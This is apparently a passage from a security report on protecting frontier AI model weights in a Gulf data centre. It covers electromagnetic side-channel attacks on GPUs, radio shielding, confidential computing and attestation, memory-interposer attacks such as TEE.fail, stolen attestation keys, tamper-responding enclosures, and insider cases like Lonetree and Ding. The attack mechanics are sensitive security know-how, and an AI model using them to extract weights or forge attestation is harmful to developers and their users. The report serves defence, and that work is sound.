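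Three years later Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked the Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication in modern AI chips. They cut the number of measurements to about 100,000 per weight on average by modelling 32 parallel calculations together instead of one. They also picked up traces of individual weights from a gaming card a metre away, behind glass, but describe that attack as "not yet practical".

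It is easier to recover a model's architecture, meaning the types, sizes and order of its layers. Each layer uses the chip's memory differently, so the emissions change from one layer to the next. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues) showed that a magnetic sensor close to the GPU can recover the architecture this way. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, a system that does so from several metres away with an antenna in a backpack. At 5 metres ModelSpy identified about 87 per cent of layers correctly, but at 7 metres only 42 per cent. A concrete wall made little difference. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

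Power use can identify a model too. *Energon* (2025) found distinct power patterns for transformers (the type of network behind most language models) of different sizes on an Nvidia A40, a data centre GPU.

| Experiment | Hardware | Access | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Probe inside the opened device | Weights from layers of a small image network |
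| Kraken at close range, Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the bare chip | All 288 weights in one layer of a two-layer network |
| Kraken at a distance, Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090 gaming card running a language model with about a billion weights | Antenna 1 metre away, behind glass | Likely values for single weights, given seven neighbouring weights |
| ModelSpy, Xiao and colleagues | Five gaming cards, each tested alone | Antenna up to 6 metres away | Architecture, no weights |
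| *Energon* | One A40 data centre card | Power readings | Differences between models of various sizes, no weights |

### How far this is from a rack of accelerators

None of these experiments comes close to copying a frontier model. The long-distance Kraken attack is the most relevant, but the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in each calculation. This left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. In three tests, the attack ranked the correct value first, fifth and twelfth. Without knowing the other seven weights, the attacker might have to consider up to 2<sup>44</sup> combinations, or about 18 trillion, for every weight in the model.

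Noise from neighbouring chips would also hinder such an attack, though perhaps less than expected. The number of measurements needed rises roughly in proportion to the noise. If all 72 accelerators in a rack were equally noisy, the 2 million measurements in the Kraken test would rise to about 144 million. An eavesdropper taking 50 per second could collect them in 33 days, and a host with a receiver next door could keep measuring for much longer.

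The eavesdropper's harder problem is knowing what the chips are calculating. The Kraken researchers supplied the inputs and repeated each one 500 times. In a commercial data centre, the accelerators process many customers' requests together, and an eavesdropper posing as a customer would control only some of them. The model is also spread over many accelerators, which run at similar frequencies. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals from different GPUs, but left this for future work. To place a probe next to a chip, an attacker would have to dismantle the cooling system of a working server, which would probably shut it down and alert the operator.

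Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist writing for SIGARCH, a professional group, concluded in April 2026 that no existing side channel could reliably recover the weights of a model with billions of weights. Rakin expects attackers to look for rougher information instead, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one uses, and to use it when training an imitation of the model. An intelligence agency may have better methods than the published ones, but they would have to be enormously better to recover the weights reliably.

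Smaller secrets are more exposed. Horvath and colleagues note that an attacker who already has the base model needs to recover only the adapter that customises it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering users' prompts and the model's answers from small devices. Encryption keys are the most exposed, because equipment may use the same one many times. Researchers began attacking encryption chips through their emissions long before they tried it on neural networks.

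The stronger reason to shield the server halls is to block deliberate transmissions, because an implant that already has access to the weights can send them out directly, without anyone having to infer them from noisy, unintended signals.

### How much shielding a hall needs

Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten. Since power falls with the square of the distance, 40 decibels of shielding reduces a transmitter's range about 100-fold. The same factor applies to the Great Seal bug, because its beam crosses the shield twice. The table starts from ranges of 6 metres for ModelSpy, an assumed 5 kilometres for a hidden mobile phone transmitter, and the FBI's figure of 24 kilometres for the bug.

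| Shielding | Share of power that gets through | Accelerator's own emissions | Hidden phone transmitter | Great Seal bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 6 m | 5 km | 24 km |
| 40 decibels | 1 in 10,000 | 6 cm | 50 m | 240 m |
| 60 decibels | 1 in a million | 6 mm | 5 m | 24 m |
| 100 decibels | 1 in 10 billion | Under 0.1 mm | 5 cm | 24 cm |

The rule breaks down very close to the source, so the shortest distances mean only that a receiver outside the wall would pick up nothing useful. For a server hall, 60 decibels of shielding and 50 metres of controlled ground would be a reasonable target. The developer has to control that ground itself. A 10-square-mile campus offers plenty of distance from the public road, but little protection if the host's contractors occupy the hall next door.

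Cooling used to be the main objection to shielding on this scale. Fans must move about 70 cubic metres of air per second to remove 1 megawatt of heat if the air warms by 12°C. At a typical air speed, that requires about 28 square metres of honeycomb vents, or 2,800 square metres for a 100-megawatt hall. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same megawatt through a pipe about 12 centimetres wide, and builders can weld a metal pipe to the shield all the way round. Racks such as Nvidia's GB300 already transfer most of their heat to liquid. The rest can go into air that circulates inside the hall and passes over water-cooled coils, which avoids the overheating that spoiled Bell's machine.

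Electricity is harder to deal with because every conductor that crosses the shield needs a filter, or it can carry an implant's signal outside, and a 100-megawatt hall draws about 144,000 amperes at 400 volts. The developer could use simpler filters for the halls and monitor the supply cables for unexpected high-frequency signals. Filters would not stop the host's electricity company from seeing how much power the site uses. That might show when the site was busy, but there is no published evidence that anyone could get weights from it.

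A shielded hall also makes implants easier to detect. In Moscow, television broadcasts masked the radio bursts from the bugged typewriters, but such broadcasts would barely reach the inside of a metal building. If staff left their own devices outside, any transmission at a phone or Wi-Fi frequency would be suspicious.

The shield has to go under the floor as well as in the walls and roof, so the developer should specify it before construction starts. At Stargate UAE, where the first two buildings are already complete, a shielded enclosure inside one hall for the most valuable model would probably be more practical. The other halls could rely on distance, permanent receivers and searches for implants.

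### Stronger protection for keys

The machines that store and issue encryption keys should have the best shielding. They might use 10 kilowatts in total, or about 14 amperes on the same kind of supply, so good filters are affordable. A small room can also meet the NSA's specification for shielded enclosures, which requires about 100 decibels of attenuation over most radio frequencies. The shielded racks in the draft SL5 Standard may suit a small enclave, but across a thousand racks the extra doors and seals would slow every repair, and the published attacks on weights do not seem to justify using them at that scale.

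Even a good radio shield may not stop low-frequency magnetic signals. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes software that makes a GPU alternate between calculation and memory access. The changing current in the GPU's power cable produces a magnetic signal that a nearby sensor can read. This signal carried 133 bits per second, fast enough to leak an encryption key in about two seconds but far too slow to leak model weights. The method worked from inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, but only up to 35 centimetres away. A radio version reached 14 metres, but shielding can block it.

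The cheapest defence against magnetic eavesdropping is to keep key-holding machines at least a metre from the walls, with no unapproved equipment in the space between. A battery system between the mains and the machines would help to hide changes in their power use. Replacing keys often would also help, since an eavesdropper who needs thousands of measurements of one key may not get enough before it changes.

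The developer's own staff should test the shield by putting a transmitter inside and measuring how much of its signal reaches the outside. They should do this before the first keys arrive, regularly afterwards, and whenever anyone has worked on the walls. Door contacts wear out, and a contractor who runs a single unfiltered cable through the shield can undo most of its protection without leaving visible damage.

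## Protecting weights inside the chips when others can touch the hardware

Metal walls and speed limits do not stop a technician who opens a server and attaches a probe to its circuits. Embassies could only keep such people out of the room, because diplomats needed documents they could read, and anyone else who got hold of those documents could read them too. A computer, however, can sometimes work on data that its owner and operator cannot read. Confidential computing aims to make this possible by using hardware inside the chip to encrypt and isolate data while a program runs. RAND's two highest security levels include it, but *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most models in service run without it.

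### From an encrypted file to a working model

The developer encrypts the weights at home and keeps the key on a server there. It can then store the encrypted file on disks in Abu Dhabi, where the file is useless without the key. Starting the model takes five steps:

1. A server at the site starts a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the operator never has.
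2. The home server sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing that number, a hash of the software it has loaded, and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The accelerator sends a signed report of its own.
3. The home server checks both signatures and compares the software with the version the developer approved. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
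4. If everything matches, the home server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

Steps 2 and 3 are called attestation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor signs with a key derived from a secret inside the machine, and the chip's manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The home server therefore relies on the manufacturer to identify genuine chips. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so, according to Nvidia, it adds no delay to individual answers.

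If the connection to the developer's home country fails, running machines can carry on, but a machine that restarts has to wait for its key. The host could use this to interrupt the service, though it could do the same by cutting the power.

The weights are still readable in some places:

| Place | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Disks and network cables | Encrypted with the developer's key |
| Inside the processor while the model loads | Readable |
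| The processor's memory modules | Encrypted by the processor |
| Link from the processor to the accelerator | Encrypted |
| Accelerator's memory | Readable on most data centre models, behind access controls |
| Accelerator's computing cores | Readable |
| Links between accelerators | Encrypted in some modes only |

The accelerator's memory matters most, because the whole model stays there for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues explain that the chip controls who may read this memory but does not encrypt its contents, since decrypting the weights for every calculation would slow the model too much. Someone who probed the memory directly or got around the firmware could therefore read the weights. Probing the memory would be difficult, because most data centre accelerators have it in the same sealed package as the computing cores, with no slot or exposed wiring between them.

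Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the weights around this memory so that a thief who copied the raw contents would have trouble reassembling the model. Their software does this with little loss of speed. They say they aim only to make theft harder, since anyone who took over the operating system could find the map and undo the shuffling.

### What current products cover

Intel and AMD sell server processors that can run confidential virtual machines. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older feature, SGX, protects individual programs. Nvidia extended the protection to its data centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation.

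The links between chips need protection because a large model is spread over many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed neural networks exactly from the traffic on an unprotected link between processor and GPU alone. Confidential mode encrypts that link. Nvidia can also encrypt NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs, but a mode called protected PCIe omits this encryption to improve performance. The developer's home server should therefore check which mode a machine is using before releasing a key.

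Some products also encrypt the accelerator's memory. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, which are outside the GPU's package and so easier to probe. This card has much slower memory than the accelerators that run the largest models.

Stargate UAE's first halls may lack part of this protection. Nvidia's GB300 systems combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own Grace processor. Grace uses an Arm design, so it cannot run Intel's or AMD's version of confidential computing. Arm has designed its own version, called CCA, but Sakurai found no production hardware for it in 2026 and had to test on an emulator. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell relies on the processor's protection to isolate its memory and verify its code. OpenAI should therefore ask Nvidia what a GB300 rack can attest to before relying on it. The next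 generation may be better, since Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack for the Vera Rubin NVL72.

The SL5 draft would remove the processor from this chain by sending encrypted weights straight to the accelerator, which would decrypt them internally and block the processor from accessing them. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that works roughly this way.

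Thiergart and colleagues also describe an attack that encryption does not prevent. Even if an accelerator runs only operations signed by the developer, an intruder who controls their order might combine harmless ones to copy data out. The accelerator could check the whole sequence, or the developer could merge the operations into larger blocks and test those for leaks. The researchers do not know whether either method is practical for everything a developer does with a model.

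### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a well-configured system only a little when it serves customers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with the protection on and off, on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. With the protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because GPUs exchange much more data during training and have to encrypt all of it.

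Poor configuration could raise the loss to between 30 and 40 per cent. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 16 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. A test program that sent 181 commands for each step of its calculation ran 2.4 times slower with protection. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands so that the processor could send them all at once, the protected version was only 4 per cent slower.

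Jain and colleagues put the usual delay at 10 to 20 per cent, which falls between the results for well and badly configured systems. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, presumably benefits from a low figure, but their method is sound because they changed only the protection between runs. They did not test whether the protection kept anyone out.

Loading a model is also fast enough. One GPU can receive encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes per second, so eight GPUs sharing a 1-terabyte model could load it in about 13 seconds.

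For the full Stargate UAE cluster, projected to cost $37.9 billion, a 3 per cent loss would be equivalent to about $1.1 billion worth of data centre, but this protection covers every hall, whereas guards and inspectors cover only the places where they work. Nvidia's tools for diagnosing slow programs also switch off in confidential mode, because they could reveal protected memory. Engineers therefore have to investigate such problems on unprotected machines in the home country.

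### Attacks through the memory slots

In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks that let someone with cheap equipment and physical access to a server break the processor's part of this protection. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Protection it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
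| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the current standard | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM alters the signals to the memory so that two addresses lead to the same location, giving an attacker access to protected data. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says that maintenance staff or a government surveillance operation could carry it out without leaving a trace. WireTap only observes memory traffic, using equipment that includes a logic analyser, an instrument that records fast electrical signals (The Hacker News, 2025).

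TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for a new data centre because it works on current processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although an earlier study had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. The interposer could watch only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes. An outsider might struggle to get both physical access and control of the operating system, but a company that operates the data centre already has both.

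The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. Suppose a memory location can hold only "yes" or "no". An eavesdropper who sees the encrypted form of each once can recognise it from then on without knowing the encryption key. The researchers built a dictionary of such matches and used it to work out the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestation.

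Weights are a poor target for this method. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks (Intel, 2026), each of which holds 16 parameters at 8 bits each. Those parameters could have far too many combinations of values for a useful dictionary. Keys are easier targets, because the processor repeatedly looks up values from a small table when it signs a report, and each lookup reveals part of the key.

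The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors are affected, as is the newer Xeon 6, which Asad and Grunseid used in their speed test. The notice repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of Intel's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it also considers these attacks out of scope. In its 2026 technical paper, Intel promises only partial secrecy against physical attacks and no protection against someone who replays old memory contents.

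This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud company, which guards its own buildings and mainly needs protection against hackers and dishonest administrators. It is much less reassuring in a building owned by a company close to the host government. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. An older form of SGX prevented this kind of attack by changing the encryption every time the processor wrote to memory, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that defence so that SGX could protect as much as a terabyte.

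Anyone fitting an interposer normally has to switch the server off and remove a memory module. The server then has to get a key from the home server when it restarts. The developer can treat every unexpected restart as a possible attack and have its own staff inspect the memory slots before it releases the key.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

A thief with a stolen attestation key can pose as a protected server without having one. The thief writes a report saying that such a server is running the developer's approved software, includes their own public key, and signs the report with the stolen key. The home server checks the signature, accepts the report as coming from a genuine Intel chip, and sends the key that decrypts the weights. If the thief also has a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps recorded from the host's network cables, they can decrypt the whole model on an ordinary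 computer.

If the home server accepts any genuine, up-to-date processor, a thief could buy a server, take it apart in a private workshop and steal its processor's key without going near the data centre. The accelerator's attestation report does not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues used an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own, and ran programs on a GPU without any protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

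The home server should therefore keep a register of individual machines and refuse keys to all others. Each processor has a unique identity number, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the attestation key to that number. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors, and the home server checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation report. A thief who has stolen a key from another processor fails this check. TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel systems. The organisation can also remove a machine from its register immediately, without waiting for the chip's manufacturer.

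Other registers work in a similar way but give different people control:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud company | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm |

At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips, so an owner's certificate would only prove that a machine belonged to G42. The developer should keep its own register of processors and add each one only after its staff have received and checked it. The register should also record which accelerators belong with each processor, to make it harder to use a report from another computer. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's identity data at deployment, so that nobody can use keys extracted earlier.

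A register forces a thief to get hold of a machine that the developer has listed, which normally means entering a guarded hall. It does not show where a machine is, so someone could take a listed server out of the building and it would still pass until the developer removed it from the list. It also does not protect against someone who attacks a listed server inside the data centre, a case that Sakurai explicitly excludes.

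The developer can make false requests harder to hide by comparing all requests with the site's records. If each of 1,400 racks restarted once a month, the home server would handle requests from about 47 racks a day. Staff could match these restarts with planned maintenance and investigate the rest. The home server should also refuse a request from a machine that already appears to be running, since someone may have copied its identity. A careful thief would wait until the real machine was off for repairs, so staff should suspend a machine's entry before opening the machine.

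The SL5 draft also calls for repeated attestation while a machine is running, with a log that nobody can secretly alter. This could detect software changes made after start-up, but a thief who can forge attestation reports could forge the later ones too.

### Enclosures that erase their own keys

Tamper-responding enclosures can protect secrets even if a thief has the device in a private laboratory. A typical enclosure surrounds a small circuit board with a mesh of fine conducting tracks, buried in hard resin. A battery-powered circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance. Drilling, cutting or peeling the mesh changes the resistance, and the circuit then erases the device's encryption keys. Keys are so small that erasing them takes a tiny fraction of a second, and everything the device had encrypted with them becomes unreadable.

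Designers also have to stop an attacker from disabling the alarm first. Extreme cold can preserve memory contents after the power goes off, and unusual voltages can cause a chip to skip instructions. Good enclosures therefore erase the keys if the temperature or voltage leaves its safe range.

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, which NIST published in 2019, has four levels. Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens a cover or door, but it may not detect someone drilling through the side. At Level 4, the enclosure must be very likely to detect penetration from any direction and must erase unprotected keys immediately, even if the device has no outside power. A Level 4 module must also respond to abnormal temperatures and voltages and resist attempts to induce faults.

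IBM has sold processor cards validated at the top level of this standard's predecessors since the late 1990s. A developer could use similar devices to store a site's long-term keys. The alarm stays active during transport, so customs officers couldn't open a module undetected even if they held it for weeks. If the keys were gone when it arrived, the developer would send another module, and no secrets would have been exposed.

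For devices that encrypt traffic between secure sites, the SL5 draft requires only Level 3, but with at least two devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers they have in mind. They would prefer equipment that the NSA certifies for government secrets, but only the government and its contractors can get it. In Abu Dhabi, a developer should use Level 4 wherever a suitable product exists, because the host may have possession of the device for a long time.

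These modules protect only what stays inside them. Before a model can run, the module has to release the weights' decryption key to a processor, and the weights then go to accelerators outside the enclosure. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection around every place where secrets are readable, including the accelerators' computing cores and memory.

### Why enclosing a rack is hard

A rack of 72 accelerators has an outer surface of about 9 square metres, roughly 200 times that of a small security card. A mesh covering it would have many more places where a track could break by accident. The mesh would also need openings for cooling. The rack produces about 130 kilowatts of heat, and removing it with water that warms by 10°C takes a pipe about 4 centimetres wide. An attacker could push a probe or a small camera through a hole that size. Builders could add bends, metal grilles and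 sensors inside the pipe, but these would restrict the flow and need maintenance. The enclosure must also tolerate pump vibration and rapid temperature changes, even though vibration and temperature changes can also be signs of an attack.

Repairs are a bigger problem. If 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year, a rack of 72 has a failure about every 14 weeks, not counting pumps, power supplies and switches. Each repair means opening the enclosure, inspecting everything inside and sealing it again, whereas a bank's security module may never need opening during its working life.

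Enclosing the trays that slide into the rack would probably be better. Each tray in a GB300 rack holds four accelerators, so at the same rate it would have an accelerator failure about once every five years. Technicians could replace a faulty tray with a sealed spare and send the faulty one to a locked workshop that the developer controls. The cables between trays would be outside the enclosures, so the links would have to be encrypted. No manufacturer appears to sell such a sealed tray, and validating one at Level 4 would be much harder than validating a card.

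Besides erasing the key, the alarm must also clear the weights from the accelerators' memory, where they are readable without the key. It could overwrite that memory, which an accelerator can do in well under a second, or cut the power and keep intruders out until the contents fade. A thief could prevent the overwriting by disabling the accelerator before triggering the alarm, so a sealed tray should use both methods.

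False alarms do less harm than they would for a bank, because the encrypted weights are still on the site's disks and the home server can send the key again. The site loses only the time needed to check the machine and restart it. However, the host could learn to set off alarms deliberately, and staff who had investigated dozens of them might start to approve restarts without checking the machine.

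Erasing the memory is enough to protect the weights. An enclosure could instead disable its accelerators permanently, which would deny a thief the chips as well as the weights. But if each rack had one false alarm every ten years, and each alarm disabled the whole rack, the site would lose about a tenth of its computing power every year.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a paper on building safety checks into AI chips, lists protection against physical attacks by states as an unsolved problem. The SL5 draft calls for chip makers to start work on protection during design and manufacture, because an attacker who altered a chip at the factory could bypass any enclosure added later. The draft lets the developer choose the mechanism. Such features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether accelerators that meet their requirements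 will be available by 2028 or 2029.

A developer opening a site before then could use simpler barriers. It could fit each server with a lid switch that cuts the power, fix the memory modules in place with hard resin, and put the racks in locked cages with vibration sensors that report to its own staff. A skilled team could defeat each of these barriers, but it would need time alone with the machine, and a mistake would shut the server down and send a new key request to the developer's home country. The developer could not replace a faulty memory module set in resin, so it would have to scrap the whole processor board.

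## Guards, engineers and local staff

The people who guard, repair and run a data centre determine whether a thief gets time alone with a server. In the mid-1980s the American embassy in Moscow relied on Soviet citizens for everyday work and on Marines to keep them away from its secrets. The KGB used one of the Soviet employees to recruit one of the Marines.

### The Marine and the telephone operator

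In June 1985 an FBI expert told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the US embassy in Moscow employed more than 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs. The Soviet embassy in Washington hired only Soviet citizens for such jobs, so the FBI had no similar access through local staff.

Committee staff who visited that December found that the secure areas had the kind of alarm system used in American apartment buildings. A better one had arrived but was in an insecure storeroom. Both systems depended on a single Marine at the main guard post to notice and act on any alarm. Staff often switched the alarms off during working hours and sometimes left secure doors open. At night there were so many apparent false alarms that nobody hurried to check them. The embassy had installed new locks and alarms by late 1986.

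Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, one of the guards, was well enough regarded to help protect the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. According to ADST's *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), Lonetree met Violetta Seina, a telephone operator and translator at the embassy, at the Marine Corps Ball that November. They began a relationship, which the Marines forbade. Seina worked for the KGB and introduced Lonetree to "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer named Aleksey Yefimov. Lonetree was soon handing over confidential information, including floor plans.

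After moving to the Vienna embassy in 1986, Lonetree gave the KGB the embassy's blueprints and bags of top-secret cables that were due to be burned. The case was discovered only because he confessed to the CIA's station chief in Vienna that December. A court-martial sentenced him to 30 years in prison, and he served nine.

### Whether the KGB got into the building

In February 1987 another guard, Corporal Arnold Bracy, told investigators that Lonetree had admitted letting the KGB into the Moscow embassy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Suspected of Letting KGB Agents Into Embassy*, investigators suspected that the two had arranged to stand watch together and had given the KGB access to the communications and CIA offices. The United States recalled all its Marines from Moscow. Visiting members of Congress wrote to each other on children's erasable pads because they assumed the KGB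 could hear everything.

The Senate committee finished its report that April, while the investigation was still under way. In its worst-case assessment, the committee assumed that Soviet agents had repeatedly spent hours in the most sensitive rooms and had therefore compromised all the embassy's documents and communications equipment.

Later investigation did not support this assumption. According to a U.S. Congress report on Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, Bracy withdrew the statement. Lonetree denied letting anyone in, and polygraph tests supported his denial. By the end of August 1987, most of the CIA team investigating the loss of its Soviet sources had concluded that Lonetree had not caused the losses. Lonetree did give the KGB documents and plans, but the public record does not show that the KGB entered the embassy with a guard's help.

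Ames was responsible for many of the CIA's losses, and had passed all the agency's required vetting. He carried secret documents out of the office in shopping bags and told the KGB about more than a hundred cases. Colleagues in Rome noticed his heavy drinking and lavish spending. One searched the office database and found that Ames was not reporting every meeting with a Soviet official, but did not tell a senior manager. In September 1987, Ames wrote to the KGB speculating that the Lonetree case would draw attention away from him. A developer that watches only its guards and local staff could likewise miss a trusted administrator.

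### The Senate committee's remedies

The committee blamed long tours of duty, combined with the ban on social contact, for making the Marines vulnerable. It recommended:

- tours of no more than six to nine months;
- guards with clean records and previous embassy experience, married if possible;
- a polygraph test at the end of each tour;
- American replacements for local staff in all high-risk countries.

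Short tours would have given limited protection against a recruitment as quick as Lonetree's. *All Marines in Moscow Recalled*, a 1987 press report, dates his departure from Moscow to March 1986, about four months after the ball. The thefts in Vienna also showed that a spy can remain useful after a transfer. A developer that rotates engineers between overseas sites could spread a compromise from one site to the next, so it should bring them home between postings and review their access before sending them out again.

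Short tours also require many more people. Filling a hundred posts takes 50 new arrivals a year if each person stays for two years, but 133 if they stay for nine months and 200 if they stay for six. The developer has to vet and train them all, and newcomers are less likely to notice when something is out of place.

Senior officials resisted polygraph tests. Secretary of State George Shultz asked William Brown, an ambassador and former Marine, to investigate the scandal. Brown suggested using a polygraph to ask ambassadors and others with access to the most sensitive rooms a single question, whether they had given anyone unauthorised access. Shultz, who had already said he would rather resign than take such a test, was furious. The tests are also unreliable, and Ames passed two while spying. American law has barred most private employers from using them since 1988, so a developer would have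 to rely mainly on interviews, financial checks and reviews of what people did with their access.

The cost of replacing local staff is harder to establish. The State Department's budget request for 1988 included $16 million for a group of measures that covered replacing foreign computer operators with Americans, security in new buildings and specialised equipment. In October 1986, during a round of diplomatic expulsions, the Soviet government withdrew its citizens from the American embassy in Moscow, and diplomats had to do much of the driving and cleaning themselves. A host government could withdraw a data centre's local workforce just as suddenly, so the developer needs enough staff of its own to keep the site safe or shut it down.

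Brown also found that senior officials were reluctant to accept responsibility for the guards, who came under both the Marine Corps and the State Department. Responsibility could be even less clear at a site with an Emirati owner, an American operator and a separate security contractor. The developer should have one named manager who is responsible for the guards at its halls and can remove any guard immediately.

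### Recruits and thieves inside technology companies

A state can recruit employees of a technology company based outside its territory. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters. According to the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026), Abouammo gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents in exchange for $300,000. Prosecutors accused a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of looking up data on thousands of users for the Saudis. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, before the authorities could arrest him.

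Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld Abouammo's 2022 conviction. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the part for obstructing the FBI because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). The case matters for data centres in the Gulf because Saudi Arabia is an American partner rather than a declared rival. It also shows the danger of giving people more access than they need, since someone who manages media partnerships has little reason to see dissidents' private details.

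Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, did need access to the files that were stolen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes Google's precautions, which included guards, badges, logs of file transfers and software that compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Prosecutors said Ding avoided immediate detection by copying material into Apple Notes, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022.

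Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement claiming to have deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, after learning that Ding had presented a Chinese start-up to investors as its chief executive. By then, evidence of the first upload had existed for 19 months. Badge scans alone cannot confirm that an employee is on site. Google found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge in the United States while Ding was in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

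A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended the thefts to benefit the Chinese government or knew that they would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding received a prison sentence of a day less than a year, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), and is appealing against the conviction.

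The Ding case is therefore poor evidence of how Chinese intelligence operates, but it is worrying that a disorganised thief went unnoticed for so long. Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Documents like these are small enough to fit under any practical cap on outgoing data.

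### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, engineers in China helped Microsoft maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, which required anyone handling its sensitive data to be an American citizen or permanent resident. Microsoft therefore had cleared Americans, called digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

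An engineer in China would take on a maintenance job, meet an escort by video, briefly describe the work and send commands for the escort to paste into the government's system. A contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor had advertised for escorts at pay starting at $18 an hour, and it required a security clearance but listed technical skills only as desirable. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that an escort would have no idea if a file called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful.

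In defence of the escort system, Microsoft said that foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data and that an internal process reviewed requests. A former vice-president said that escorts received training and that audit logs could reveal problems. Nobody has publicly shown that a spy used the system. But NIST already advised that escorts for maintenance staff should be technically qualified as well as cleared, and many of Microsoft's escorts apparently did not meet that standard.

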